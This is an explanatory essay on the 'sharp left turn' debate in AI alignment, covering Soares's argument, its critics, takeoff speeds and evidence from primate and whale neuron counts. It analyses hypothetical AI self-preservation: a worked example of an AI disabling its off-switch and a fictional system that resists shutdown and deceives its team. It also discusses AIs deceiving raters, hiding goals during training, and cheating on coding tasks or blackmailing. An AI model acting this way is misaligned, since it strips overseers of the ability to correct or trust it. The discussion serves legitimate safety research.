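# The sharp left turn in AI, cultural criticality and metasystem transitions

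## What is the dispute about?

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) at which a system's capabilities generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. The system could then do many things nobody trained it to do, but would no longer pursue what its designers intended. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, introduced the phrase in 2022, and researchers have argued since then about whether such a turn is likely. Much of the argument concerns human prehistory, because Soares and his critics explain the rise of *Homo sapiens* differently and so make different forecasts about AI.

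### Humans and chimpanzees

About 98.6% of the DNA letters match in the regions of the human and chimpanzee genomes that biologists can align, according to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), a post on the biology blog Sandwalk. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon, and the difference in power between the two species looks far too large for their genetic differences to explain.

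Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, bases one explanation on the human mind. Natural selection never bred humans for rocket engineering, but minds that evolved to handle the problems of ancestral life turned out to be general enough for it. Soares expects some AI system to become similarly general, and to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats.

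The rival explanation is based on cultural transmission. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, observes that when an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, whereas humans pass on part of their learning to the next generation. Once they pass on enough, knowledge can grow faster than it is lost through death and forgetting. Some writers compare this threshold with the step from single cells to multicellular bodies. On this account, brains had been learning quickly all along, and culture suddenly allowed that learning to accumulate. Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI training, and therefore no reason to expect the same kind of jump there.

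### The terms

One example illustrates most of the machine-learning vocabulary. Suppose a shop trains an assistant to answer complaints by email, and wants customers' problems solved.

*Capability* is what a system is able to do, regardless of its goals. Writing clear, persuasive prose is one of the assistant's capabilities, and it is equally useful for arranging a refund and for talking a customer out of one. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers intend. An assistant that writes well but flatters angry customers until they give up is poorly aligned.

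*Generalisation* means applying learned behaviour to situations that were not in training. If the assistant was trained on emails about late parcels and can handle its first email about a broken lamp, it has generalised. Capability can generalise when alignment does not. The assistant might write as fluently about lamps as about parcels, yet steer lamp owners away from refunds, which it never did with parcels. Soares worries about the same kind of failure on a vastly larger scale.

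A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it later encounters. The shop creates one when it starts to sell insurance. A shift is self-generated when the system's own actions cause it, as when the assistant's charming replies lead lonely people to write in for company. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) applies the idea to human history, in which people invented ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, and then had to choose among options their ancestors never faced.

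*Gradient descent* is the procedure by which most current AI systems learn. A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, gradient descent computes which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

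Here $w$ is the weight, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. A toy network that multiplies its input by a single weight, and should turn 2 into 6, has the loss $L = (2w-6)^2$. At $w = 1$ the slope $dL/dw$ is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.8. The next step raises it to 2.28, and further steps approach 3, the correct weight. The procedure corrects errors only on the training examples, so the network's behavior on other examples depends on what it happened to learn.

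Gradient descent searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and a search can produce a learner that also searches. Natural selection searched through genomes over many generations and produced crows. A crow that tries different ways of opening a nut is searching for a good action within its own lifetime. Natural selection is the *outer optimiser* and the crow's brain is an *inner optimiser*. In AI, gradient descent is the outer optimiser, and a network would count as an inner optimiser if it had learned to compare possible plans and choose among them by some standard, which may differ from the loss function.

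Two terms come from the study of evolution. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. A woman shares half of her genes with her child and on average a quarter with her full sister's child, so saving two of her sister's children does about as much for her genes as saving one of her own. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge that each generation inherits, improves and passes on, so that it exceeds what one individual could invent. For example, no sailor could survey all the coasts of an ocean in one lifetime, but a sailor can buy a nautical chart, correct the position of one reef and leave a better chart to the next buyer.

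### Three questions under one name

The debate often merges three questions: whether AI capabilities will jump, whether alignment would survive a jump, and whether human evolution is evidence about either. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A large jump in capability and a failure of alignment are separate events, and a sharp left turn requires both. Its probability is the probability of the jump multiplied by the probability that alignment fails given the jump. To use made-up figures, if the first is one in two and the second is one in five, the probability of a sharp left turn is one in ten. Evidence that AI is improving fast makes a jump more likely, but it may not change the probability that alignment fails given a jump. Alignment can also fail gradually, without a jump.

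Soares expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly and alignment to fail when they do, and he cites the human case in support of both claims. Pope rejects the human case as evidence for either, but he describes two ways AI progress could still accelerate suddenly. AI systems might come to contribute more to AI research than humans do, or they might seek out new training data for themselves, for instance by running very fast cycles of biological experiments. He expects present alignment techniques mostly to carry over in both cases, so a person can expect a sudden jump in capabilities without expecting alignment to fail.

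Other combinations of these views also have defenders. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that human evolution is relevant but considers it a success, because natural selection produced a powerful species that still broadly does what selection favours. Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection resembles AI training too little to provide detailed lessons, but he is mostly pessimistic about alignment because of a different analogy. So even if Pope were entirely right about the evolutionary evidence, that would remove one argument for the sharp left turn but leave the forecast itself undecided.

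The question about evolution also differs from the other two, which are about what AI systems will do and can in principle be settled by observing them. Whether the human case is evidence depends first on what caused the human jump and then on whether the same cause operates in AI training, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about it.

### Fast and slow takeoff

This dispute grew out of an older one about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander traces the older dispute to a 2008 public debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change over decades, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, who expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over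 the gradualist side in 2018 and debated Yudkowsky at length in late 2021.

The research group AI Impacts records that "fast takeoff" has been used to mean one lasting minutes to days, but notes that people rarely make clear what would count as a takeoff having happened. Christiano therefore proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. "Slow" is relative here, and Richard Ngo (2020) remarks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even Christiano's slow takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

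Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because inventions have precursors. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is still worth a great deal of money. The effects of that earlier AI should therefore show up in the economy first. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Yudkowsky answers that a smooth curve in the technology can produce an abrupt change in the world. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while a rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same. Weaker systems might also leave little trace in economic figures, because regulators hold them back or because the systems hide what they can do. Yudkowsky also doubts that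 the underlying curve is smooth. His favourite comparisons are the first aeroplane and the first atomic bomb, neither of which had a predecessor that did the same job nearly as well.

In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky argues that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons, but the first changed little while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so a simple, untried change could have made them much better at all three. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products and will adopt any easy improvement they find. Alexander compares the chimpanzee lineage to a company that improved its products for years before setting up a sales department. Yudkowsky answers that humans were not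 selected for nuclear engineering either, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals were enough for it, so a method that general must exist for AI developers to stumble on.

Alexander was persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. Christiano's reply explains how so much ability could lie unused for millions of years, but it rules out a similar surprise from AI only to the extent that developers can recognise and measure the abilities that matter before they arrive.

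The pace of takeoff affects what people can do about it. In a slow takeoff, governments and researchers can see problems developing and test systems slightly less capable than humans, though many competing companies and states will have conflicting aims. In a fast one, solutions have to be worked out beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may decide the outcome.

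A sharp left turn is a mismatch between how far an AI's capabilities generalise and how far its alignment does, so it differs from a fast takeoff, which is defined by its speed. Soares says he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself and which drives many stories of fast takeoff. He notes that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. The mismatch could also develop slowly. Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years long, and fears that people will waste the time. A fast takeoff could also happen without a sharp left turn, if an AI went quickly from human ability to far beyond it while still doing what its designers intended.

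### The main texts

Soares published his essay in 2022, the same year as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which touches on the same idea. In August 2022, Vika, Varma and colleagues tried to make the claim more concrete in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*. Pope replied on 11 April 2023, and Cannell's essay and one by Kaj Sotala on genetic fitness followed that year. Beren Millidge and Katja Grace joined the argument in 2024, and Byrnes reviewed both sides in 2025.

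## What does the sharp-left-turn argument claim?

Soares expects a sharp left turn by default, but does not think it is inevitable. He thinks alignment is a scientific problem of roughly normal difficulty, but that almost nobody is working on its central part. He also sets a low standard for success, and would call an AI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

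### The four premises

Soares is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with abilities broad enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. His argument is informal, but it has four premises:

1. Many different training tasks teach an AI the same general lessons about thinking accurately and acting effectively.
2. Good reasoning is therefore an *attractor*: training can start from many different points and still lead there.
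3. The goal that this reasoning serves is a *free parameter*. No attractor of similar strength pulls it towards the goal the designers prefer.
4. Almost any goal gives an AI *instrumental incentives*, which are reasons to do certain things as a means to something else. Staying switched on is an example. These incentives wear away the restraints that designers trained into the AI earlier.

An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points, just as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. Soares compares good reasoning with arithmetic. Anyone who pools four people's bags of apples and divides them between two people must follow the laws of arithmetic or get the wrong number, and the same laws apply to every other sum. He adds that natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, which suggests that the attractor is easy to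 reach. The strength of this evidence depends on what made humans special. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Richard Ngo doubts that human ways of thinking changed fundamentally after the split from chimpanzees.

In a satellite navigation system, the destination is a free parameter. Reports of closed roads improve the map, and a better map improves the route to every destination, but no correction to the map determines where a driver ought to go.

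Decision theory has a formula that keeps beliefs and goals apart in the same way. An agent that follows it picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

The sum runs over possible outcomes $s$. $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to outcome $s$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(s)$ is how much it values that outcome. When an agent expects a plank to hold and falls through it, the experience corrects $P$. Nothing corrects $U$ in the same way. Suppose one version of the shop's email assistant values satisfied customers while another values customers who stop writing. If every training customer who stopped writing was also satisfied, both versions choose the same replies and have the same loss, so the loss does not lead gradient descent to favor one goal over the other.

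Neural network training also favours simple solutions, which might break the tie. But according to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, this bias helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". On that view, AIs misunderstanding what their supervisors want is not the main problem.

A made-up example shows how an incentive could override a restraint. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 100 and expects a 30% chance that its operators will stop it if it leaves its off-switch working. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 70. Disabling it is worth 100, minus any aversion to doing so that the AI learned in training. If that aversion counts for 40, disabling the switch is worth only 60, so the AI leaves it alone. If the AI instead values the task at 1,000, leaving the switch alone is worth 700 and disabling it is worth 960, so the AI disables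 it even though its aversion is as strong as before.

The example works only because the aversion has a fixed weight. A restraint that grew with the stakes, or that ruled out disabling the switch, would still hold. Soares accepts that a technical solution could keep an AI aligned, so his fourth premise is about the restraints that ordinary training produces.

### The story of OpenMind

Soares illustrates the argument with OpenMind, a fictional team that trains AI systems in video games and simulated environments. One system learns to pursue objectives that the team describes in English. The team trains it to let characters designated as operators remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. It learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for having a low impact on the world. It also learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's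 opponent, as readily as other questions. The team concludes from these results that alignment was easy.

Then the system's abilities extend far beyond its training. The team had earlier fixed its habit of convincing itself that bad situations were unlikely, and that fix still works. But the shutdown training fails, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the team when that is useful.

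Wishful thinking makes an AI worse at achieving almost any goal, so later tasks keep reinforcing the lesson to avoid it. Accepting shutdown also gets in the way of almost any goal, so the AI has more reason to resist shutdown as it gets better at pursuing its goals. Tests inside the games would not have revealed this difference, because the system passed those for both lessons.

The story assumes that the system learned to accept removal as a habit separate from its goal. If it had instead learned to want the operators to stay in charge, resisting them would have defeated that goal. The assumption depends on the premise that goals have no attractor, but this premise supports it less than it appears to, because a goal with no attractor may still be easy to set. A driver can enter a destination into the navigation system in seconds, even though the system has no natural destination. Similarly,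 a capable AI will already know a great deal about what people want, so a small amount of further training might be enough to direct it.

In a follow-up essay, Soares replies to an imagined critic who says that nobody needs a subtle grasp of ethics to see that killing everyone is bad. He agrees that some concepts are easier to aim at than others. But he says this does not explain how to make an AI's behaviour follow the chosen concept after its capabilities generalise, or how to check which concept it is following. He thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build an AI that reliably turns as much matter as possible into diamond, even though diamond is a far simpler concept than truthfulness or human welfare.

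A commenter on the original essay went further than the imagined critic, claiming that alignment does have an attractor. The commenter argued that an AI trained on complicated rewards will acquire many conflicting values, and that settling those conflicts requires something like human moral reasoning. But the commenter also expected *corrigibility*, the disposition to let people limit, correct or shut down a system, to generalise very badly. OpenMind's shutdown problem would then remain even if the system acquired decent values.

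### Yudkowsky's version

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) but emphasised feedback more. When an AI holds a false belief, its predictions fail and "reality hits back". A faulty method of forming beliefs also produces bad predictions, so gradient descent can repair it. But a goal that fits all the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere produces no error for training to correct. He concluded that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which an optimiser can find, but that alignment has no such core.

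AI companies train their systems against bad behaviour, so goals also receive some feedback, but Yudkowsky argues that this feedback measures the wrong thing. Human raters make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns the mistakes too. It could also get high ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the rating process. By contrast, deceiving an inspector won't stop a weak bridge from collapsing.

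Yudkowsky also argues from distribution shift. Developers cannot train an AI in situations where its mistakes would kill them. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, where it will have new options and probably new ways of thinking. This problem would remain even if good reasoning were not an attractor, so his case does not depend entirely on the premise he shares with Soares.

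He thinks corrigibility is especially fragile. He compares it to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception for the sums in its training, but the exception conflicts with the rules of addition it has already learned, so he expects it to fail on unfamiliar sums. The comparison assumes that deferring to people contradicts effective reasoning as plainly as 555 contradicts addition. That assumption is open to doubt, because an employee can be very good at a job and still stop when the manager says so.

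### What Soares does not claim

A sharp left turn need not involve recursive self-improvement, so the absence of such self-improvement would not count against Soares's argument. High scores on moral questions would not count against it either. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, may answer moral questions as well as they answer others, but Soares considers this little evidence either way. He observes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but it does not follow that a cleverer chimpanzee would be more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its appetites and eat only to spread its genes. Knowing which answers people approve of is a capability, and it does not determine what an AI does with that knowledge. Soares therefore expects AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security.

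### Where the new abilities would come from

One objection to the argument is that training shapes abilities and goals together. Soares attributes it to an imagined version of Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real one. Each gradient descent update gives the AI a little information about how to succeed and a little about what counts as success. If the loss function measured exactly what people want, developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned.

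Soares answers that this assumes all the AI's gains come from training. Much of what humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than in their genes, and he expects AIs to make many of their gains outside gradient descent too. His rivals emphasise culture, but he also uses it in his own argument, to explain how a learner could improve faster than the process that shaped it.

The DeepMind researchers who analysed his claim in 2022 suggested some ways this might happen. An AI might write notes to itself, or search for the instructions that make it perform best. It might gain a lasting memory, with little visible effect until its stored knowledge reaches a critical point. Or it might discover a way of thinking that lets it do a week's worth of reasoning with the computing power it previously needed for a day's worth.

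If an AI learned in these ways, designers could no longer correct its goal at each step. That alone would not make the goal bad, since an aligned AI that kept notes would presumably use them for aligned purposes. Gains outside training make misalignment harder to repair but do not explain its origin, so Soares still needs his premise about free parameters.

### The DeepMind restatement

Vika and colleagues broke the forecast into separate claims. Vika is Victoria Krakovna, whom the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn* introduces as a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The claims are:

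- An AI's capabilities generalise far, to many domains that its training did not target.
- Its capabilities in these domains all generalise at the same time (optional).
- They generalise in a sudden transition and not continuously (optional).
- Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition.
- People cannot intervene, because they notice too late or because they cannot fix the alignment in time.

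The two optional claims make the scenario more dangerous, but a person can reject both and still accept the others. The Alignment Forum's short definition of the term, *Sharp Left Turn*, also leaves out suddenness.

Researchers can test the claims about capability without knowing anything about an AI's goals. To check for far generalisation, they can give a system tasks unlike any in its training, although it is hard to be sure what a vast body of training data left out. To check whether abilities arrive together, they can compare successive systems and see whether scores in unrelated domains rise at the same time. If the systems are closely spaced, the comparison would also show whether the rise is sudden.

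The claim about alignment techniques is only partly testable. Each time a more capable system appears, researchers can apply the old techniques to it and see whether they still work. A failure would support the claim directly, while a success would be weaker evidence against it, because the techniques might still fail at the next increase in capability. Whether people could intervene depends on how closely companies and governments watch their systems and how fast they can act, which no test of an AI model can settle.

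*DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects this analysis and a second part on how to get through a sharp left turn safely. The plan is to find a model with good goals before the turn and rely on it to preserve them. A model that cares about human welfare has a reason to avoid becoming one that does not, much as a person might stay away from Las Vegas for fear of becoming a gambler.

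In this plan, the model should acquire good goals before it understands that it is an AI in training, because a model with bad goals that already understood its situation could hide those goals until training was over. Developers would have to detect goals and self-knowledge as they emerge, and start again if they appeared in the wrong order. The researchers acknowledge that current methods of looking inside neural networks may not be good enough for this.

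A commenter objected that the plan guards against the wrong failure, a change in the AI's goals during the turn. The AI may instead keep its goals and stop doing what people want, because those goals never matched what people wanted. For example, the assistant that values customers who stop writing would keep that goal, and greater capability would only help it find more effective ways to silence people. Krakovna replied that a model sufficiently committed to helping people would ask them for guidance when its old concepts no longer fitted. Her reply works only if the model has that commitment before the turn, so most of the difficulty is in finding such a model.

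Soares's essay describes both kinds of failure. In one, the turn reveals that alignment was shallow all along, as the commenter says. In the other, growing capability breaks alignment properties the system really had, as with OpenMind's shutdown training. The distinction matters because better tests before the turn might expose a goal that was wrong from the start, but could fail to show that a working restraint will break when the stakes rise.

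### Do accurate thinking and goal pursuit arrive together?

For the turn to be as dangerous as Soares fears, an AI must become good at pursuing its own goals at about the time it becomes good at science. The first commenter on his essay asks why the two would happen together. The commenter grants that thinking accurately has a logical structure, and that pursuing goals coherently, for example by avoiding shutdown, has one too, but says an AI might come close to mastering the first well before it mastered the second.

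The commenter uses a comparison with physics to suggest that accurate thinking and goal pursuit could share a deep structure and still arrive decades apart. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, and someone who knew this before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people who learned to produce enormous amounts of energy would soon produce enormous amounts of matter. They did not, because making one kilogram of matter takes about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules (by $E = mc^2$), which is nearly three years' output from a one-gigawatt power station.

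In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives a partial answer by putting the question of what the world is like in the same category as the question of which actions would give it certain properties. A scientist has to choose experiments as well as interpret them, so an AI that does original science needs some skill at planning.

But being able to find a plan is different from having a lasting goal of one's own. A chess program finds excellent plans for winning but does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program. In the AXRP interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo draws a related distinction between several things people mean by general intelligence, including coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over long periods. An AI could do well on the first two and badly on the third.

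If scientific skill came first, people could use AIs that had it to work on alignment before facing AIs that would resist correction. This is consistent with Soares's attractor premise that training leads to good reasoning, because the premise doesn't specify the order in which the parts of good reasoning arrive. Companies have a commercial reason to build AIs that pursue a task for days without help, which may shorten any gap between the two kinds of AI, but this incentive comes from the market rather than from the nature of intelligence.

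### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote several of its central passages to attack them in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). The three co-founded Mechanize, and they say critics accuse the company of work that will destroy the world.

In the quoted passages, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that what an AI comes to want has any simple, predictable relationship to what developers ask for. They write that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. They see the main difficulty as the gap between "before" and "after". Developers can test their methods only before, while the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. Afterwards, the methods have to work on the first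 try, and the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

The book repeats the 2022 claim that training does not determine an AI's goal, but in stronger terms. In the 2022 essay, Soares said that nothing comparable to the capabilities attractor pulls an AI towards its designers' goal. The book says it is almost impossible to get the intended result with any form of training.

The role of speed has changed more. In 2022 Soares expected alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as capabilities leapt forward. In the book, the gap depends on how powerful the AI has become, and an AI could cross it slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, however fast they grew. They can therefore accept gradual progress and still predict disaster.

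Barnett and colleagues answer that a gradual transition gives people time to learn. Many agents are between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. AIs will pass through a similar range, and developers can correct problems as they appear, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when OpenAI's models became much easier to control. This is a good reply if partly capable AIs reveal their faults. An AI that hid its aims would reveal much less. But AIs that hide their aims badly should appear before AIs that hide them well, so a gradual transition would probably give at least some warning.

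### Could evidence count against it?

Barnett and colleagues' main complaint is about method. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists, and they argue that a theory without such predictions is in practice unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers trained the AIs to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

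The comparison leaves out some of what people know about colleagues. Colleagues are human, they have long histories, and nobody adjusted their brains thousands of times until they acted friendly. Friendly words from an AI are therefore weaker evidence than friendly acts from a colleague, but they are still some evidence, particularly when the AI keeps behaving well in situations its trainers did not foresee.

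Soares had anticipated the charge in a footnote to his 2022 essay. He listed in advance some observations that he would not count as evidence against his view, such as AIs giving good answers to moral questions, so that nobody could later accuse him of explaining them away. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind if it undermined his model. So could seeing AIs pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds and hoped to recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that had not taken the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, because he thought most of the available warning signs had already appeared.

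The footnote makes the theory falsifiable in principle, but with thresholds this vague an outsider cannot tell when it has failed. Probability theory imposes a further constraint. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a sharp left turn is coming and $E$ the observation that today's AIs behave badly in some test. Then

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose $H$ and $E$ each start at 50%, and bad behaviour would raise the probability of $H$ to 60%. Good behaviour must then lower it to 40%, because the two results must average to the original 50%. So anyone who counts a failed test as evidence for the theory must also count a passed test as evidence against it.

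Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current behaviour as evidence. In an online appendix to their book, they list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AIs, from cheating on coding tasks to blackmail, and say their theory predicts them. Barnett and colleagues find the behaviour recognisably human and also rare. Regardless of who is right, Yudkowsky and Soares must accept that a fall in such behaviour as AIs grow more capable would count against their theory. Soares's footnote does not change this, because good answers to moral questions and good conduct on coding tasks are different observations.

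## Did a new kind of brain or culture set humans apart?

Soares treats the rise of *Homo sapiens* as the only real example of general intelligence developing. Humans use machines to fly much faster and higher than other animals and to carry far more cargo, and he argues that the trends in such measures changed sharply when the species appeared. Most of his critics accept that there was a jump but dispute its cause.

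The *architecture premise* is the claim that a new brain design, not culture, caused this jump. Design here means how a brain's parts connect and learn, as distinct from its size.

### Cannell's contrast

Cannell attributes the architecture premise to Yudkowsky and rejects it. He favours the view that people acquire their distinctive abilities as mental programs learned through language, rather than the view that genetic adaptations gave humans a new "core of generality" that other animals lack. In his account, such programs need a brain with a vast number of connections between neurons. In one of his examples, a child memorises the sums of single digits, learns a short procedure for longer numbers from other people, and can then add numbers of any length.

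*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with about ten times the "training compute", the total calculation a learner performs while it learns. A brain three times as large does roughly three times as much calculation per second, and a development period three times as long gives it three times as many seconds, for a factor of nine. Cannell attributes the remainder to small adjustments, some of them to the architecture, so even he leaves a little room for changes in design.

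Cannell thinks this increase was enough for language to emerge, which then let people compress their thoughts and share them. He calls this step the "turing transition", after the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. No computer is more general than that, so he expects the transition to happen only once. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a learner could improve enormously after the transition without becoming more general. Two computers can be equally general in this sense while one is a million times faster.

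Yudkowsky may not hold the premise in the pure form that Cannell attacks. When arguing against Christiano, he cited a fourfold increase in neurons, which is a change in size. A commenter on Cannell's essay also objected that Yudkowsky's forecast does not depend on the assumptions Cannell lists.

### Does Soares need the premise?

In his 2022 essay, Soares writes that humans have "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous" and chimpanzees do not, but he names no new brain design. He also mentions the objection that humans beat other animals only by inventing culture, and that nothing already inside human culture could gain the same kind of advantage. He declines to argue the point there.

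His forecast requires only that humans crossed some threshold that an AI could also cross. Byrnes describes one such threshold without mentioning brain design. He argues that scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Chimpanzees cannot do this. A species might gain the ability through a larger brain, a stronger tendency to learn from others or a new kind of circuit, and Byrnes's argument holds in each case.

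The premise would still support Soares's forecast of a jump in AI capabilities. If one modest change in design gave humans abilities that other apes lack, AI developers might find a similar change by chance. If those abilities came mostly from accumulated culture, the human case supports a jump in AI only if AI systems have yet to gain something comparable, and Pope says they already have. The other half of Soares's forecast, that alignment will fail, doesn't depend on the premise, because a bigger brain or a richer culture could also lead a species away from what natural selection favoured.

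### Counting neurons

Neuroscientists long looked for something exceptional in the human brain, partly because elephants and whales have larger ones. Many settled on the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. But in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) points out that capuchin monkeys score well above gorillas on this measure, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

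Her laboratory counts neurons instead. The researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, leaving only the cell nuclei floating in liquid. They count the nuclei in small samples and use an antibody to find what fraction came from neurons. If a brain region yields 100 millilitres of liquid with 2 million nuclei per millilitre, and half the nuclei are from neurons, the region had 100 million neurons.

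With this method, the researchers found about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. About 16 billion of these, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and language. Other mammals have a similar share of their neurons in the cortex.

The counts also show how brains grow as they gain neurons. The relation has the form

$$M = kN^{b}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the brain, $N$ the number of neurons, and $k$ and $b$ are constants for a group of animals. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give $b$ as about 1.29 for mammals other than primates and 1.13 for primates. A non-primate brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore almost 20 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only about 13 times as heavy. Primates can fit far more neurons into a skull of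 manageable size.

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) used earlier estimates of these rules to calculate that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain of over 45 kilograms and a body of 109 tons. A primate with as many neurons would have a brain of 1.45 kilograms and a body of 73 kilograms, close to a human's. *The Human Brain in Numbers* therefore describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, and Cannell relies on this view.

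### What the elephant does to the count

The total number of neurons in the brain can't explain why people are cleverer than elephants. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The researchers suggest that elephants may need so many there to handle signals from the trunk and very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

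The researchers concluded that neurons in the cortex are what matter. This is plausible, but they had earlier proposed counting neurons in both the cortex and the cerebellum, and they dropped the cerebellum after finding an animal that did not fit. A better test of the revised idea would be an animal whose neurons they had not yet counted.

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) reported in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex. That is more than any other mammal studied, including humans. They used stereology, which estimates the total from samples of tissue viewed under a microscope. Herculano-Houzel's group suspected that too few samples had inflated the estimates for whales. The group predicted that a pilot whale would have only around 3 billion cortical neurons,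 based on its counts in hoofed mammals, the whales' closest living relatives on land.

Stereologists had estimated that minke whales have 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In September 2025, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reported only 3.2 billion for one minke whale, about what the scaling rule for hoofed mammals predicts. This supports the rule, but they counted half of one brain and doubled the result, and nobody has yet recounted a pilot whale by this method. Herculano-Houzel co-wrote the paper, which acknowledges that the high counts, if correct, would undermine her hypothesis about cortical neurons and intelligence.

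The human figures are uncertain too. Alain Goriely questioned the total in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), and Roberto Lent, who helped develop the method of dissolving tissue, defended it in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) compares three sets of counts with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each set, the highest count was at least about double the lowest.

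The average human has about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or an orangutan. But if two healthy people can differ by the same factor, doubling the count does not by itself explain the human jump. Although some of the spread among people may be measurement error, the counts are better evidence that the human brain follows the primate pattern than that its size caused the jump.

### Is it only a bigger primate brain?

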